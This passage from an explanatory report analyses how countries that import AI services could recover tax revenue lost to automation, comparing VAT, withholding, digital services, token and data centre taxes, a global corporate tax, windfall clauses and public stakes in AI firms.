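| Nothing | $100,000 | $20,200 | $14,700 |
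| $40,000 | $60,000 | $12,120 | $22,780 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | $4,040 | $30,860 |

At a fee of $40,000, almost two-thirds of the loss would occur even if the AI were free, because the government taxes profit at a lower rate than wages. The remaining $8,080 is lost because the fee goes abroad.

The loss also depends on what happens to the employee. If they find a new job that costs the new employer about $65,000 a year, the government breaks even. Taxes on dividends, and VAT on what the firm's owners spend, would recover some more revenue.

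Governments could lose a lot of tax revenue if many workers don't find such jobs. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood note in *The future of tax policy* (2026). In the worst case that Windfall Trust considered in another report, labour displacement would cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The US Congressional Budget Office has raised the less alarming possibility that AI creates enough new work to offset the loss.

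### A simulated economy that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a June 2026 paper by Leonard Wossnig of University College London, compares several taxes in an economy where AI and robots do nearly all the work. The model has four sectors: 2,000 households, one firm that represents all business, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment one sector makes goes to another, so money can't appear or vanish.

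The firm splits routine tasks between routine workers and robots, and cognitive tasks between cognitive workers, such as analysts, and AI. The automated share rises on a fixed schedule, from half of all tasks to about 95% of routine ones and 99% of cognitive ones.

Any manufacturer can build similar robots, so competition drives down the profit from owning them, but the owner of the AI model has no such competition and charges well above cost. Wossnig sets this markup, the AI rent, at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13% of the country's output. A firm using the model pays the rent abroad as a licence fee and deducts it from its taxable profit.

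Wossnig also runs the model with the AI owner living in the country, as in the United States. The rent then stays in the country and makes wealth more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.60 instead of 0.54. The coefficient is 0 when all households are equally wealthy and 1 when one household owns everything. A 5% wealth tax brings it back to about 0.54, since the government can tax the owners where they live.

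A country that imports AI looks more equal only because the people who receive the rent live elsewhere. Its problem is that the foreign owner uses the rent to buy local businesses and eventually holds 69% of the country's capital. A wealth tax on residents doesn't reach that owner. The table shows how other taxes perform in the long run.

| Taxes in the importing country | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, share of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
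|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0% | 69% |
| With a 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| With a 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| With a 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| With the robot tax and the AI levy | 5.2% | 48% |

Corporate tax raises almost nothing because the firm deducts the licence fee and competition eliminates its other profit. The robot tax is hard to avoid, but robots earn little rent. The levy on AI revenue resembles a digital services tax. It raises nearly as much as the withholding tax with a rate one-third as high, because it applies to all the value that AI adds, about 37% of output, not just to the rent.

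The location of the servers hardly affects how much the levy and the withholding tax raise, because customers still pay for the AI in the taxing country. In Wossnig's scenario where 80% of the computing moves abroad, both taxes raise as much as before.

Wossnig argues in the paper's abstract that taxes on computing power or tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes, would also largely miss the rent. But the paper's economic model does not include tokens, and Wossnig did not simulate either tax, so this conclusion is not a result of the model.

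### What drives the results

The percentages in the table are simulated outcomes, not forecasts. Wossnig assumed the size of the rent rather than estimating it from data. For an economy the size of Britain's, a rent of about an eighth of output would be roughly $500 billion a year, more than twice what the generative AI industry now earns worldwide.

The ranking of the taxes doesn't change when the markup varies between 10% and 40% of the value added in cognitive work, but this is only limited reassurance because the ranking mostly follows from how the model is built. If the rent is a deductible fee paid abroad, a tax on the fee necessarily reaches it, while corporate tax doesn't. The simulation is more informative about how firms' behaviour changes the amounts.

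Tax revenue depends more on where the owner books the rent than on where it keeps its servers. If the owner can book it in a tax haven, revenue from the strongest combination of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. A government would therefore need to base the tax on what local customers pay, regardless of which subsidiary bills them.

The owner might also respond to the taxes by **supplying less AI**. In that case, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, and the levy raises between 5% and 25% less than it would without this response. Revenue still rises as the rate increases to 40%, but the model limits how much damage the taxes can do in each period, so it can't show that high rates would be safe.

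The owner's share of the country's capital depends on how it spends the rent. In the main version, it can spend the rent only on local assets, and it ends up with 69% of the capital. If it instead spends all the rent on goods to take home, it ends up with none of it, but the country's output is about 30% lower because less of the money goes into local investment.

Competition could remove the rent, for example if open-weight models became as good as the best closed ones. The foreign owner would then earn no rent for the government to tax. This may still be the best outcome for a small country, since its firms and households would keep the money they would otherwise have paid the owner.

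The model leaves out tax treaties, trade retaliation and the gains to customers from cheaper goods. The 30% withholding rate is higher than treaties usually allow.

### Five taxes on the same $1 billion

In the earlier example, a country buys $1 billion of AI services a year from an American firm with no presence there. Suppose households and businesses each buy half. The rates in the table are illustrative, and the yields assume that customers don't change how much they buy.

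| Tax | What it applies to | Yearly yield | Who can avoid it | Who probably bears it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT at 15% | Sales to local customers | $75 million | Businesses, which reclaim it | Households | Few legal ones |
| Withholding tax at 10% | Businesses' payments to the foreign firm | $50 million without a tax treaty, probably nothing with one | Companies that buy through a foreign office | The AI firm, unless its contract passes the tax on | Tax treaties |
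| Digital services tax (DST) widened to AI, at 3% | The AI firm's revenue from local users | $30 million | AI firms below the threshold | The AI firm and its customers | American tariffs |
| Token tax at 10% of the bill | Households' use of AI | $50 million | People who run their own models | Mostly households | Counting tokens, American tariffs |
| Data centre tax at 10% of electricity costs | Servers in the country | Nothing, since the servers are abroad | Any firm that puts its servers elsewhere | Data centre owners, then their customers | Competition for data centres |

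VAT raises the most revenue, but the country's own households pay it. If the AI firm absorbed half of the digital services tax (DST), $15 million of the DST revenue would come from abroad, possibly more than the VAT collects from abroad.

Who bears a withholding tax depends on the contract as well as the treaty. Suppose a business owes an AI firm $100,000 and the contract says the firm must receive the full amount after tax. At a 10% rate, the business pays $111,111, of which $100,000 goes to the firm and $11,111 to the tax authority. Small businesses usually can't negotiate better terms, though a large bank might.

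Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI services that people buy for themselves and exempting those that businesses use in production. Like a digital services tax, a tax on business purchases accumulates along the supply chain, and it also discourages productive investment.

The exemption is a problem for a country that imports AI because it covers the firm that replaced its employee. Neither VAT nor a token tax on households would collect anything from the $40,000 fee the firm pays for the AI. (In the EU, banks and insurers are a partial exception, because they generally can't reclaim VAT.) A 3% DST would collect $1,200 and a 10% withholding tax $4,000, while the government has lost $22,780. Recovering the full loss would require a 57% tax on the fee, which would make the AI far more expensive or drive the supplier away.

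A tax on foreign AI suppliers would raise some revenue and may be worth having if their rents grow, but it can't fund a welfare state that has lost its wage taxes. Most of the missing revenue would have to come from elsewhere. The obvious place to start is the firm's extra $60,000 of profit, because the government already has the right to tax it.

A data centre tax suits countries that host servers for users elsewhere, as Malaysia could. If a data centre spent $500 million a year on electricity, a 10% tax on that spending would raise $50 million, though the owner might build the next one in another country. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which would benefit from avoiding such a tax, but this argument against the tax is common among economists.

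In India, by contrast, an August 2026 bill proposed simplifying the tax holiday for foreign companies that use Indian data centres, according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

### The case for and against a token tax

AI laboratories charge software developers by the token, which is often a word or part of a word, so a government could add a tax to the existing bills. Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would help countries without AI firms of their own, because it applies where the customer is. An AI firm couldn't avoid the tax by running the model in a low-tax country.

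They propose that cloud companies check how many tokens an AI firm reports, in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the AI firm's reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that doesn't settle the number, the firm pays a standard amount based on the normal use of that type of model.
3. As a last resort, the firm must let auditors examine how its system generates text.

Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably, so a token tax introduced now would need the third. Even with better methods, a small country might struggle to get the records, because the cloud company may be American too.

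The main technical objection to a token tax is that each AI firm decides what counts as a token. Suppose a firm charges $5 per million tokens, and a government adds a tax of 25 cents per million. If the firm redesigns its system so that each token covers twice as much text, and doubles the price per token, customers pay the firm the same amount for the same service, but the government collects half as much tax.

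Falling prices cause the opposite problem. A tax of 25 cents is 5% of a $5 price, but 25% if the price falls to $1. Dave Friedman, a critic whose arguments Wossnig summarises, says that prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. At that pace, a $5 price would fall to 2.5 cents after a year, and the tax would be ten times the price. Customers who always buy the newest model see smaller price cuts, but no fixed tax per token would stay sensible for long.

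A fixed tax per token would also be higher for some languages than others, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Separate rates for each language and model, which Irwin and colleagues suggest, would reduce this problem but make the tax much more complicated.

A token tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids nearly all of these objections. At 10%, the government collects the same amount however the firm counts tokens, and the tax falls automatically when prices fall. Irwin and colleagues define their tax this way. But such a tax is a sales tax or a DST under another name, and a government that already has VAT could collect it without counting tokens. The term "token tax" is already used loosely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from AI models, according to Wossnig, and Bloomberg Government calls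 his proposal a token tax.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers would escape either version. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study an international register of advanced chips. The register would help governments find such companies, but it would be intrusive and hard to agree on. The loophole matters less for a country that imports AI than for the United States, because a bank in Lima that runs a free model pays little or no rent to a foreign laboratory.

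A tax on American providers could also push customers towards foreign ones. This is a serious objection in the United States, but it is weak in Peru because the leading providers there are all foreign and a tax on local sales can cover them all.

### AI taxes that governments have adopted or proposed

Some governments already tax AI services under broader laws. Indonesia has appointed AI firms to collect VAT, and Kenya's levy on foreign providers' digital revenue presumably covers chatbots. Taxes specifically on AI are rarer, and most proposals for them come from American politicians.

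Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. The tax applies to servers in Virginia, not to AI services, so it would not suit a country with many AI users and few data centres.

As late as May 2026, no one had formally introduced an AI tax bill in the US Congress, Bloomberg Government reported. Several proposals followed within months:

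- In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in shares.
- In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on data centres and limits on their tax benefits, according to Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*.
- Representative Greg Casar's bill would put an excise tax on AI tokens. The money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads, as Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

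These are bills and plans from individual legislators, not government policy. If a US token tax covered the tokens that American firms sell abroad, customers in other countries could help pay for American child care.

European politicians have been vaguer. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that AI should be taxed across Europe but admitted that he didn't know how. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many options, from taxes on computer equipment to taxes on layoffs, but it is meant for American governments, which have far more of the AI industry within their jurisdiction.

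### A progressive global corporate tax

Some proposals would share AI profits without each country having to tax them separately. Windfall Trust proposes a global corporate tax that would build on the OECD's two-part plan, with higher rates for the largest and most profitable multinationals.

The proposal would first enlarge Amount A, the right of market countries to tax part of a firm's profit above a 10% margin. Their share would rise from 25% to as much as 50%. In the $1 billion example, a 50% share would raise the country's revenue from $10 million to $20 million, still less than a 3% DST would raise.

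It would also raise the global minimum tax from 15% to perhaps 25%. Windfall Trust roughly estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion a year worldwide. Like the current minimum tax, the higher tax would bring little revenue to a country where a company has only customers.

A higher minimum tax would raise nothing from AI laboratories while they make losses, but it could raise a lot from the companies that supply and distribute AI. Microsoft's effective US federal tax rate was 2.4% and Amazon's 1.4%, according to figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, cited by Ramzanali. These rates are low partly because American law lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment early, which delays some of the tax rather than cancelling it.

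The United States would have to agree to all of this, and it has already rejected Amount A and won an exemption from most of the minimum tax. So would the other members of the Inclusive Framework, including Ireland and Singapore, which would have reason to object to a larger Amount A. Large firms might also split up to avoid the higher rates. Windfall Trust accepts that its plan is long-term and hopes that an economic upheaval would make governments more willing to cooperate. It could, but an upheaval that made AI profits enormous would also give the United States more to lose by sharing them.

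### Windfall commitments

A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share its gains widely if it makes a transformative breakthrough. It needs approval from the company's directors, and perhaps its shareholders, but not from any government.

Suppose an AI firm promises to give away 10% of its yearly profit above $100 billion. If it earned $300 billion, it would owe $20 billion. Divided equally among the world's people, that would give a country of 10 million about $24 million a year, more than the country would receive from Amount A in the $1 billion example. A country would get its share even if it had bought nothing from the firm, so the poorest countries would gain far more than from any tax on sales.

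The weakness is that the firm chooses the terms. It might set the threshold so high that it never pays, or count free access to its own products as payment. A promise would be most credible as a binding contract signed before anyone knows which firm will win, when it costs the owners little. Getting one signed becomes harder once investors have paid $1.5 trillion for a company expecting to keep the profits.

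Governments could also interfere, because they treat AI as a matter of national security and restrict how widely it spreads, as *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out. The paper also warns that the United States or China could use shared benefits to win influence, much as they use foreign aid. Earlier promises are not encouraging, since many poorer countries have shared genetic resources for medical research under international agreements but usually received little of the benefit. The paper suggests that countries with large markets, such as India, could demand better terms in return for access to them. India might manage this, but most small countries have little to bargain with.

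### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owns shares in an AI company receives part of its profit without taxing it. Sanders' bill would require the leading AI companies to give half of their shares to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil income, according to a New York Times column quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at the company's value when it listed, or about $2,200 for each American.

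Only Congress and the president would have to agree to the bill, but other countries would get none of the money unless U.S. lawmakers and the president chose to share it. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* says the money would go to Americans or be distributed in another way that Congress chose. The bill would also hurt foreign shareholders. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, would lose half its stake in any company the bill covered.

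Other governments can't force an American company to give them shares, but they can buy shares without a new treaty. The United States can block foreign investments on national security grounds, though it is unlikely to object to a small passive stake in a listed company. The bigger obstacle is that share prices already include expected profits. A country could put the revenue from a digital services tax or VAT into a fund that holds these shares, so that it gained if AI firms became much more profitable than expected. But it would lose money if they didn't, and a government that needs the revenue for schools this year can't wait for a return.
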